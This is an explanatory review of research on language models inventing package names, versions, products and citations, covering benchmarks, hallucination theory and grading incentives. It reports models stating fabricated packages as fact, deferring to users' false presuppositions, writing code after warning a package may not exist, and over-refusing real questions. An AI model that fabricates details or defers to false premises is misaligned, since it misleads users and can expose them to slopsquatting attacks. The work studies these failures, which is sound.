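# Invented Products, Packages, Versions and Citations as Evidence of What Language Models Know

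## Why a made-up name tests what a model knows

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present products, software packages, version numbers and scholarly papers as real when they do not exist. The names of these nonexistent things are called *fabricated names*, and researchers class them as a form of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Fabricated names can do harm, since an attacker can register an invented package name and wait for someone to install it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. They are also useful for testing models. Anyone can look up whether a package or a paper exists, so a count of fabricated names gives some measure of how well a model separates what it has learned from what only sounds right.

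One such invention led a company to change its product. Soundslice runs a website that turns photographs of sheet music into notation that users can play back and edit. Holovaty (2025), in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations began to appear in the site's error logs. The screenshots contained ASCII tablature, a way of writing guitar music in ordinary typed characters, which the scanner had never supported. After weeks of puzzlement, Holovaty tried ChatGPT and found that it was telling people to open a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it. New users kept arriving expecting this to work, so the company built the importer, which had been near the bottom of Holovaty's list for the year.

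The feature was a reasonable guess, since Soundslice imports music and plays it back, and guitarists write tablature. But the feature did not exist when ChatGPT described it, so the claim could not have come from knowledge of it.

### How a plausible name comes out

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A four-token name therefore takes four choices, and its probability is the product of the four tokens' probabilities. Unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool or a database, no step checks the finished name against a list of things that exist.

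OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains why a model's output can be well formed but false. Spelling and matching parentheses follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. A pet's birthday follows no pattern, so a system couldn't work it out from any number of pet photographs. The form of a name is as regular as spelling, but whether anyone gave that name to a particular thing is an arbitrary fact, like the birthday.

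For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 names. To make up conferences and events, they split real names into recurring frames, such as "Methods in", and more specific fillers, such as "Intelligent Human", then combined frames and fillers that had never appeared together. One result was *Methods in Intelligent Human*, and Google's Gemma 3 12B answered a question about it as though it were real. Two fluent English speakers also rated the plausibility of invented technical terms and rare real ones. Scores for the two sets of terms did not differ significantly, so a person judging by sound alone would do little better than the model.

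### Packages, registries, versions and cutoffs

Much of the evidence comes from software, where it is easy to check whether something exists. A package is a bundle of code that programmers reuse. The Python Packaging User Guide defines it as a versioned archive file that a user downloads and installs. A *package registry* is the public store that holds these files. The registry for JavaScript is npm, whose documentation describes it as a database of packages, each made up of software and metadata. The registry for Python is PyPI. When a programmer runs an install command with a package's name, the registry supplies whatever is registered under that name.

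Version numbers distinguish successive releases of a package. Under Semantic Versioning, a common convention, they take the form X.Y.Z. The last number goes up for bug fixes, the middle one for additions that leave existing uses working, and the first for changes that break them. This convention makes a false version number easy to produce. If a project has released 2.3.0 and 2.3.1, then 2.3.2 looks plausible whether or not it exists.

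A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, describe a model with a September 2023 cutoff that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris games. They call the answer wrong but not a hallucination, because it agrees with what the model learned. The cutoff makes names difficult to interpret, because a package published a month after it is as unfamiliar to the model as one that was never published.

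Researchers therefore have to check whether a name was real when the model produced it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, compared each package's creation date with when a model produced its name, and counted the name as fabricated if the package was created later. By the same rule, ChatGPT's statement about tablature was a fabrication when the first users read it, although Soundslice later made it true.

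Finding a package's name in a registry does not prove that the model knows the package either. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, report a model that recommended a package for reading oscilloscope files. A package of that name exists, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool. A check that only tests whether the name exists would pass this answer, so such checks probably undercount inventions.

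### Why an ordinary wrong answer tells less

A model that gives the wrong year for a battle may never have learned the year, or it may have learned it and failed to retrieve it. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, showed that both happen. They sorted trivia questions by whether each model consistently answered them correctly when asked directly. They then changed the prompts and found that the models gave wrong answers to questions they could answer. To check the sorting, they adjusted the models' internal activations during generation, which can only help if the model has stored the right answer. The adjustment removed up to 22% of the errors on questions the models could answer, and less than 8% of the errors on the other questions.

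A nonexistent thing has no correct details for a model to retrieve, so any specific information about it is ungrounded, as Jung and Gonen point out. A grader can therefore work without an answer key, judging only whether the response treats the thing as real.

Dasu and colleagues make a similar argument about code. A good debugger can fix a faulty loop in a program that uses real libraries, but a program that imports a nonexistent library can't be fixed without removing the import. A failed test on an ordinary programming task doesn't distinguish between these errors. When nobody could satisfy the request, however, every attempted solution is ungrounded.

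The method's weakness is that nonexistence is hard to prove. Jung and Gonen treated a name as nonexistent if it had no exact match in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that some of their names may be real, either because Dolma missed them or because people coined them after 2023. Checking a registry is more reliable, but it only works for packages.

Jung and Gonen partly answer another objection, that nobody needs information about imaginary diseases or conferences. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name, they compared how often models abstained on invented names and on real ones. The correlation was 0.76 for rare real concepts and 0.32 for common ones. Obscure real things thus seem to lie, along with invented ones, just past the *knowledge boundary*, the line between what a model can reliably recall and what it can only guess.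 Similar abstention rates do not establish that the same mechanism produces them.

### Planted names and volunteered names

Researchers obtain fabricated names in two ways. In the first, they put a *planted name* into the prompt to see whether the model accepts it. Psychologists first used this method on people. In the over-claiming questionnaire, respondents say which terms they are familiar with, and some of the terms are fake. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports an early attempt to give the questionnaire to a GPT model. The measure was dropped after the model scored perfectly twice, but later, harder tests do not support that result.

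A *volunteered name* is one the model produces itself. Churilov gave five recent models about 40,000 ordinary programming questions each and checked every package they mentioned against the registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist.

Made-up names test both whether a model recognises that a name refers to nothing real and how readily it contradicts the user. In Jung and Gonen's main test, six models failed to abstain on 16.2% of questions that asked outright whether the invented thing existed, and on 33.4% of questions that assumed it existed and asked what it meant. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports the same tendency for false claims in general. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B model judged 72.7% of false claims correctly at the weakest of five levels of presupposition and 15.5%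 at the strongest. The claims were false at every level, so much of that drop must come from the model deferring to the question.

Volunteered names are free of this pressure and closer to daily use, but they don't show how a model would treat a false name supplied by a user. The two designs can rank the same registries in opposite order. Dasu and colleagues planted package names in requests to 17 models, which accepted the nonexistent npm packages on 94% of prompts and the nonexistent PyPI modules on 63%. In Churilov's count of volunteered names, every model invented a larger share of its Python packages (4.4% to 6.0% of mentions) than of its JavaScript packages (1.7% to 2.9%). The models and denominators differ, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Still, a model can apparently accept most of the invented JavaScript packages that a user supplies, even if it seldom invents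 them unprompted.

Even within one study, the *hallucination rate* depends on whether it measures the share of responses that contain a made-up name or the share of names that are made up. Of the five models Churilov tested, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mention (5.0%) but the lowest per response (2.2%). It declined or returned no usable code on 31.5% of the prompts, which lowered its per-response rate because a response without packages can't include a made-up one.

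### Four possible outcomes

A model asked about a real or invented thing can either accept it or doubt it, which gives four possible outcomes. Doubting a real thing, or declining a request about it, is *over-refusal*, and accepting an invented thing is *fabrication*. A fair test needs to count all four outcomes, as a hypothetical example with 100 real and 100 invented names shows.

| Model | Real, accepted | Real, doubted | Invented, accepted | Invented, doubted |
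|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tells most apart | 95 | 5 | 20 | 80 |

If only the invented names are counted, the model that doubts everything has a perfect score and beats the only useful model in the table. Over all 200 names, it is right 100 times, the same as the model that accepts everything, while the useful model is right 175 times. Subtracting the share of real names doubted from the share of invented names doubted also shows the difference. The useful model scores 75 percentage points, and the other two score zero because they treat real and invented names the same way.

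A model can reject most invented names simply by declining most questions. Bang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 13% of invented names, against 42% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also declined 83% of questions whose answers were in Wikipedia, while GPT-4o declined 4%. The comparison is imperfect because the Wikipedia questions asked for precise details, and a model may fail to recall a detail without doubting that the subject exists.

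Dasu and colleagues used closer controls. They made impossible requests possible with the smallest change they could, such as replacing a nonexistent package with a real one that does the same job. The models they tested wrongly refused 1 of 1,547 such requests but wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible ones, so almost all the errors came from accepting impossible requests.

### Calibration, abstention and a confident tone

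*Abstention* means replying "I don't know" or "that doesn't seem to exist" instead of answering. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

OpenAI illustrates the difference with a model that has to guess a stranger's birthday. If the model gives "September 10" a probability of 1 in 365, its confidence is accurate, but if it then answers with that date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. So a calibrated model can still fabricate constantly. A model that declines every question never fabricates, but it gives no evidence that it can tell which questions it could have answered. Calibration becomes useful once someone sets a confidence threshold below which the model must abstain. Calibration does not require wide knowledge. OpenAI notes that a small model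 with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

In OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong, with nearly the same share of correct answers (22%, against 24% for o4-mini). Abstaining more often made the newer model much better for users, but it still got 54% of the questions it attempted wrong.

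When these studies call a fabrication "confident", they usually mean the wording. Dasu and colleagues use the label for complete code without any caveat, which made up 66% of the hallucinated responses in their study. That figure is approximate, because their automated judge and human labels agreed on such behaviour in only 67% of cases. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a study of general factual questions, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Emphatic words such as "definitely" were rare, at 2.1%, so a confident answer is mostly a plain statement. Hedges were somewhat more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but the wording barely distinguished the two, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

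A response that contains a fabrication is not an abstention, even if it includes a caveat. Bang and colleagues give an example in which a Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico and added, "That's about all the factual information I can confidently provide". They count this as acceptance. Dasu and colleagues likewise count a response as a hallucination if it warns that a package may not exist and then uses it.

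A model may state an answer flatly even when its internal certainty is low. The simplest measure of that certainty is the probability the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. In one setting in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), only about 20% of a Mistral model's wrong answers had a probability above 0.5. This measure can mislead when the answer is a name, because token probability reflects how well each token follows from the ones before it. Once the model has written the first half of a plausible name, it may assign the second half a probability close to 1, whether or not the thing exists.

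## The statistical case that models will invent names

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Developers then adjust it in post-training to be more useful and accurate. Theorists have shown that pretraining alone should produce some false statements, even if everything in the collection were true. A further argument is that these statements persist after post-training because of how developers score their models. The usual examples in this work are birthdays and lunches, and package names differ from both in ways that weaken the conclusions.

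### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from a rule. Their example is who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, and why. Any training set contains some such facts and misses many more.

The bound depends on how much the collection misses. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the data alone, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose ten documents contain one fact each. One fact appears in four documents, another in three, and the remaining three documents each have a fact of their own. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that an eleventh document will contain a new fact is the share of documents whose fact appears exactly once, here 3 in 10. This works because a document removed at random can stand in for the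 next one to arrive, and the chance that its fact is missing from the other nine is 3 in 10. With n documents, the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

Kalai and Vempala add two assumptions. There are far more plausible false statements than true ones, and nothing in the training data shows which of the unseen statements are true. They call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text about that often, on average. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in real text. Since the model has no means of picking out the true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. With at least 99% probability, the result is:

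share of generated statements that are false ≥ once-seen share − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Suppose a collection has a million documents, 200,000 of them contain a fact found nowhere else, and there are a million false statements for every true one. If miscalibration is 0.02, the bound is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.173, so at least 17% of the statements the model generates would be false.

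The bound can't be made much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that memorises every fact it has seen and divides a total probability equal to the once-seen share evenly among everything else. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the once-seen share.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the once-seen share, starting from about zero. They then held that share fixed and gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. Miscalibration rose and hallucination fell, in some cases by half, as expected from a formula that subtracts miscalibration. A comparable test on a commercial model would be difficult because outsiders rarely have the training data, and Kalai and Vempala concede that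 their kind of calibration may be impossible to compute for many models.

### From generating statements to judging them

The 2025 OpenAI paper by Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, covers errors of every kind by comparing the task of generating a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can use it to judge statements by accepting those to which it gives a high probability. If this method misjudges many statements, the model must also generate many errors.

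To make this exact, the paper divides all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E, and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. The judge faces a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

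err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is usually small.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability of the accepted statements under the model with their total probability in the training distribution.

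The judge's mistakes explain the factor of 2. When the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it counts at least twice as much in generation as in judging. When the judge rejects a valid statement, the model has given too little probability to something that occurs in real text. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, as a group, as much probability as real text does. The valid statements in that group can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

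If some people's birthdays never appear in the training data and the text always states a date, the judge can do no better than chance, so err_iiv is about one half. With 364 wrong dates for each right one, the inequality gives an error rate of at least 99.7% minus δ, which is what random guessing would produce. A good model judges spelling almost perfectly, so err_iiv is close to zero and the inequality does not require any errors.

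The once-seen bound follows as a special case, and this version allows for prompts and for training text that includes "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2023 formula guarantees no minimum error rate here, because its term for true and false statements would be 300/364, or 0.82, which is larger than the once-seen share. In the new proof, that term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The allowance for sampling error is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, this is 0.015, so the minimum error rate is about 18% before subtracting miscalibration.

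### Calibrated output and honest confidence

In these theorems, "calibrated" has a narrower meaning than in most discussions of hallucination. It describes the distribution of a model's outputs, not how confident the model tells a user it is. Suppose that when people write about an obscure person's birthday, they give a date 60% of the time and say they don't know 40% of the time. A model that has never seen the date is calibrated if it does the same, but the dates it gives will almost always be wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors and represents its knowledge honestly, but it is badly calibrated in this sense because real text usually gives a date.

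Pretraining favours imitation because it scores a model on the probability it gives to real text. If the model gave some group of statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling that group's probability would improve the score, so training tends to remove the mismatch and leave the model calibrated. Post-training can change this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues conclude in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards, which fits that conclusion. But those results come from a multiple-choice exam, and Kalai and Vempala caution that this is a different kind of calibration from theirs.

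*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI replies that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models without further adjustment. A developer could easily build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". The two positions differ mainly in what they count as failure. Xu and colleagues compare a model with a function that gives the correct answer to every input, while OpenAI treats "I don't know" as a valid response. OpenAI's standard seems more useful for package names, because a user who is told "I don't know" isn't given an invented package to install.

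Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent a model from making false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are at most 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. If unseen statements make up 10% of a model's output, then on average at least 9.99% of its output will be false, whether or not it is calibrated. Within this framework, more training data does not remove the problem unless the model also never says anything that was not in that data.

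That result is less bleak than it sounds, because the framework has no notion of truth apart from what the source of the training text might contain. It does not account for a model that checks new statements by reasoning. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination while a model continues to produce new text. Their experiment was also small, using simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and language models judged whether each output could be a review. The share of unacceptable outputs closely tracked the share of new ones, but Das and Srivastava leave open whether this holds for modern language models.

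### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, so OpenAI attributes the remaining errors to incentives. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns none. A developer who selects models by their scores will therefore favour those that guess. OpenAI examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. One was SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes a set of tests, so a patch that relies on a guessed package name can score no lower than no patch at all.

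The remedy is to take points away for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, and let q be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is:

q − L(1 − q) = (1 + L)q − L

If a correct answer earns one point, an error loses L points, and declining to answer scores zero, then answering has a positive expected score only when the model's probability of being right, q, is greater than L/(1 + L). When an error loses one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When an error loses three points, the threshold is 75%.

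| Points lost for an error (L) | Answer only if q exceeds | Expected score at q = 60% | Expected score at q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A tester who wants a particular threshold t can reverse the formula and set L = t/(1 − t). (For a threshold of 75%, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

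The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. Without a penalty, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains far more often, by two points per hundred questions on SimpleQA. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. Both would have scored higher, at zero, by abstaining on every question.

OpenAI also wants testers to state the penalty in the question, because a model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its results under a simple precaution, in which it answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject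 it. When the instructions stated the scoring, the models scored higher with the precaution at every penalty. With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and without the precaution all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

The experiment shows that scoring can determine which method looks best, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing benchmark scores. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also points to training on human ratings as a possible cause, since people tend to prefer responses that agree with them. This preference may matter more for planted names, where abstaining means contradicting the user.

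Another objection is that a single model may be unable to follow many different thresholds. Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this, but its hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to a step in the training method that removed most of the information about the size of the penalty, and they succeeded after changing that step. They also note that the answering rule guarantees the chosen accuracy only if q is the true probability of being right and the model follows the rule exactly. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that stating payoffs can help on factual questions even without training.

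### How far the theory reaches package names

The once-seen bound suits birthdays because no list of everyone's birthday exists and one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Neither is true of packages. A registry can list every name it holds, and a model developer could include that list in the training data several times. The once-seen share for whether a package exists would then be zero, and the bound would not require the model to invent any names.

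Kalai and Vempala make the same point about scholarly references. A paper usually appears in several indexes and on its authors' web pages, so the share of references seen only once in training should be low, and there is no statistical need for a model to invent titles. They suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many references along with everything else it learns. In the talk abstract *When calibration goes awry*, Kalai calls references a notorious source of hallucinations even though the Good–Turing estimate for them is small. The theorem therefore does not explain one of the best-known forms of invention.

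The bound may fit packages better when the fact is what a package does. A little-used package might have only one page explaining its purpose, and a programmer who asks for a tool to do a particular job needs that information. Kalai and Vempala note that a constant share of items often appears exactly once however large a collection becomes, and that developers deliberately remove duplicate text. But none of these papers measures the share that appears once for packages, so the bound doesn't predict a rate.

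The theorem also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another, but package names follow patterns. A name that joins a well-known framework to a common task is much more likely to exist than a random string. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness by multiplying the third term of the bound by a factor r, which limits how far the most likely unseen statement can exceed the average. In the earlier example with a million documents, an r of 1,000 would raise that term from 0.0003 to 0.3. This exceeds the once-seen share of 0.2, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. A model that has learned how programmers name things might sometimes guess a real name it has never seen.

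The validity inequality is a better fit because it holds whatever causes the judge's mistakes, including missing information, limited capacity and misleading patterns. Naming conventions help a model reject strings that no programmer would choose, but they don't show which of the remaining names someone has registered. If a pretrained model misjudged 10% of a balanced test of real and plausible invented names, it would have to invent names in about 20% of its output, less the two correction terms. The figure depends on which invented names count as plausible, because a test full of absurd names would be easy and the inequality would then require very few errors.

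Neither theorem predicts the rates that Churilov and other researchers measure in released products. The models in those products have been through post-training, so they may be far from calibrated in the sense the theorems require. The theorems apply even less well to planted names. They assume prompts like those in the training data, or no prompt at all, and a question about an invented thing may have no true completion other than a correction. Kalai and Vempala's example is a prompt that begins to list the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami".

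Kalai and Vempala's explanation for invented references suggests a remedy for invented packages. A model that lacks room to store every name can consult a database when it writes an answer, and they argue that this makes sense even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. A coding assistant could write new code but take package names from a list. OpenAI adds that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards an invented answer when the search finds nothing.

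## Experiments that ask about things that do not exist

The theorems give little guidance on planted names, so the evidence must come from experiments, and their results vary widely. Bang and colleagues found that one large Llama model accepted about 2% of invented businesses, events and products. Dasu and colleagues found that an even larger DeepSeek model wrote code for all 22 of their requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. In their study, the request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of model explained 15%.

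### How researchers make up the names

A good planted name sounds real but refers to nothing. The more natural a name sounds, the more likely it is that someone has already used it, so each team needed a way to check that its names were not in use.

Bang and colleagues ran two tasks. For the first, they swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They kept only the combinations missing from their sources, a taxonomic database with more than 145,000 records and a list of 250,000 medicines. This left 8,000 names, such as *Penapis lusitanica* for an animal. For the second, language models generated names for invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Because models often recognise names they generated themselves, two models generated names and a third combined them, with three models taking turns in these roles.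 The researchers checked the results with a web search. The final set had 1,950 names, of which only 150 were products.

Jung and Gonen recombined frames and fillers to name conferences and events. For technical terms, they also made new words by splitting real ones at common prefixes and suffixes and joining the halves. For example, they combined *enteric* and *macromolecule* into *entermolecule*, then replaced *nuclear* in *nuclear chemistry* to get *entermolecule chemistry*. They searched the Dolma text collection for each name in four capitalisation styles and dropped any name with a match. That left 62,411 names, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were events, works and places.

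This check works best for OLMo-7B, which its developers trained on Dolma, because a name missing from Dolma is also missing from that model's pretraining text. For other models, the name may have appeared elsewhere in the training text. Exact matching also misses real things whose names have the same words in a different order, and some of the invented names, such as *Ava Tropical depression*, read like rearranged real ones. It is also unclear how realistic the names are. Raters found the invented events and works less specific than rare real ones. The two raters who judged the plausibility of technical terms agreed barely more often than chance would predict, so their scores are weak evidence that the invented terms pass for real.

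Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 programming requests by hand, each with a note explaining why nobody could satisfy it. Of the requests, 118 ask for something theoretically impossible, such as counting exactly how many different items appear in a data stream using a fixed amount of memory. Most of the others name software that does not exist, including packages, compiler options and versions. A registry can show whether a public package exists, but it can't rule out a private package with the same name inside a company.

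### How often models accept them

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models of the GPT-4o generation, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest. They measured the share of prompts on which a model treated the invented thing as real. The table gives this share for seven of the models, along with the share of questions about real facts from Wikipedia that each declined to answer.

| Model | Accepted recombined species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined questions about real facts |
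|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

All 13 models accepted more of the recombined species and medicines than of the businesses, events and products. The paper's text contradicts this at one point, but its figures are clear. One possible reason is that biologists have named a huge number of species that few texts mention, so an unfamiliar Latin name gives little cause for doubt.

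The number in each Llama model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The 8B model's low rates are hard to interpret because it declined most questions of any kind. The 70B and 405B models are easier to compare because they declined real questions about equally often. The 405B model accepted 11% of the recombined names, while the 70B model accepted 41%. In this comparison, the larger model seems better at telling real things from invented ones.

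Sometimes a model abstains for reasons unrelated to the name. Google's Gemma models gave no information about the invented medicines, but they also declined to discuss real ones.

All three teams used a language model to grade the answers. Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the models tested. It matched human judgements 94.8% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 11% from one of 41%, but because the grader disagreed with human judgements about one time in twenty, a measured rate of 2% could really be twice as high or close to zero.

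Dasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, which also saw the note explaining why each request was impossible. It agreed with one researcher's labels on 94% of 138 responses. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researcher reviewed every disagreement before settling the labels. The judge's errors largely cancelled out, so its count of 47 hallucinations was close to the researcher's 45.

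By this measure, the models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They answered the remaining 15% soundly, for example by correcting a misspelt package name. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. All 17 models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

The rate also depended on the programming language. Outside npm and PyPI, the models accepted 87% of nonexistent Rust packages, 76% of C header files, 63% of Go modules and 33% of Java interfaces. Each category had only 6 to 20 requests, so the ranking is approximate.

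Even the model with the lowest rate, MiniMax-M3, could invent elaborate details. When the researchers asked it how to clean up user-supplied HTML with a nonexistent package, it described the package as a lightweight tool from Microsoft, gave an install command and documented its options. A developer who trusts Microsoft would have less reason to check the registry.

### When the question assumes that the thing exists

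A model that accepts a planted name may be mistaken about the thing, or it may be deferring to the user. Jung and Gonen's work helps somewhat to separate the two, because they asked several kinds of question about the same names. In some questions they asked directly whether the thing exists, and in others they asked what it means, when it originated or took place, and where.

The table gives the researchers' hallucination rates for six models. A model's rate is the percentage of its responses in which it did not abstain. The researchers drew real names from 17 collections, and each collection counts equally in the rates.

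| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Without Gemma 3, the averages would be considerably lower, at 10.2% for questions about existence and 22.8% for questions about meaning. But all six models accepted more names when the question was about meaning.

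The difference also sets a minimum for how often the models were inconsistent. If they accepted 33.4% of names when explaining what they meant and 16.2% when asked directly whether the things existed, then for at least 17.2% of names, on average, a model gave an explanation in the first case and expressed doubt in the second. A settled belief that the thing exists can't account for those explanations.

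Asking directly whether something is real may also prompt a model to express doubt, because people seldom ask this unless they suspect that it isn't. The 16.2% could therefore overstate how well the models recognise invented names in ordinary use.

Presupposition does not explain everything either. Asking when something happened also assumes that it happened, yet Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 1.4% of names when asked this way, fewer than when asked whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about a date or place calls for a specific answer, whereas many different answers could pass as a meaning. In a smaller test with 1,060 terms, questions about a term's etymology, uses and related concepts also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places.

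Some invented terms have a meaning a reader could work out. *Levamisole dermatitis*, for example, would presumably be a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Under the judge's instructions, a response counts as an abstention if it breaks the name into parts and offers a guess, but as a hallucination if it states the same reading as fact. So part of the 33.4% may be sensible interpretation without a caveat, which is a milder fault than inventing a date.

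The wording of the rest of the request also affects how often models hallucinate. Dasu and colleagues put each programming request into one of ten settings, such as a casual question or a task from a manager. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example to go in internal documentation and 63% of those presented as part of modernising a service. The rate was 44% for casual questions and 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language. The rate in the documentation setting was 21 percentage points higher than in the casual and learning settings, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34.

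Requests that mentioned a deadline (52%) or a technical lead (56%) fell in the middle. The effect therefore seems to depend less on social pressure than on whether the work sounds already decided. If so, a tool that turns a team's task list into prompts could carry a higher risk than a chat window where someone asks a question. The evidence is only suggestive, because each request appeared in just one setting, with 21 to 32 requests per setting, though the ranking held after the researchers adjusted for the average difficulty of each category. Testing every request in all ten settings would give a cleaner result.

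The clearest sign of deference is what Dasu and colleagues call *hedged compliance*, in which the model warns that the thing might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then writes the code anyway. This happened in 19% of the hallucinated responses. It made up 4% of hallucinations from CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, two of the oldest models, and 29% of those from the three models with the lowest hallucination rates.

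They read this as two stages of learning, in which a model first learns to notice a bad request and later learns to act on it. That is speculative, since they compared finished models and did not follow any model through training. The correlation across models was also weak (−0.46, p = 0.06). But the warnings are in the text, so at least some of these failures happen even though the model has expressed the relevant doubt.

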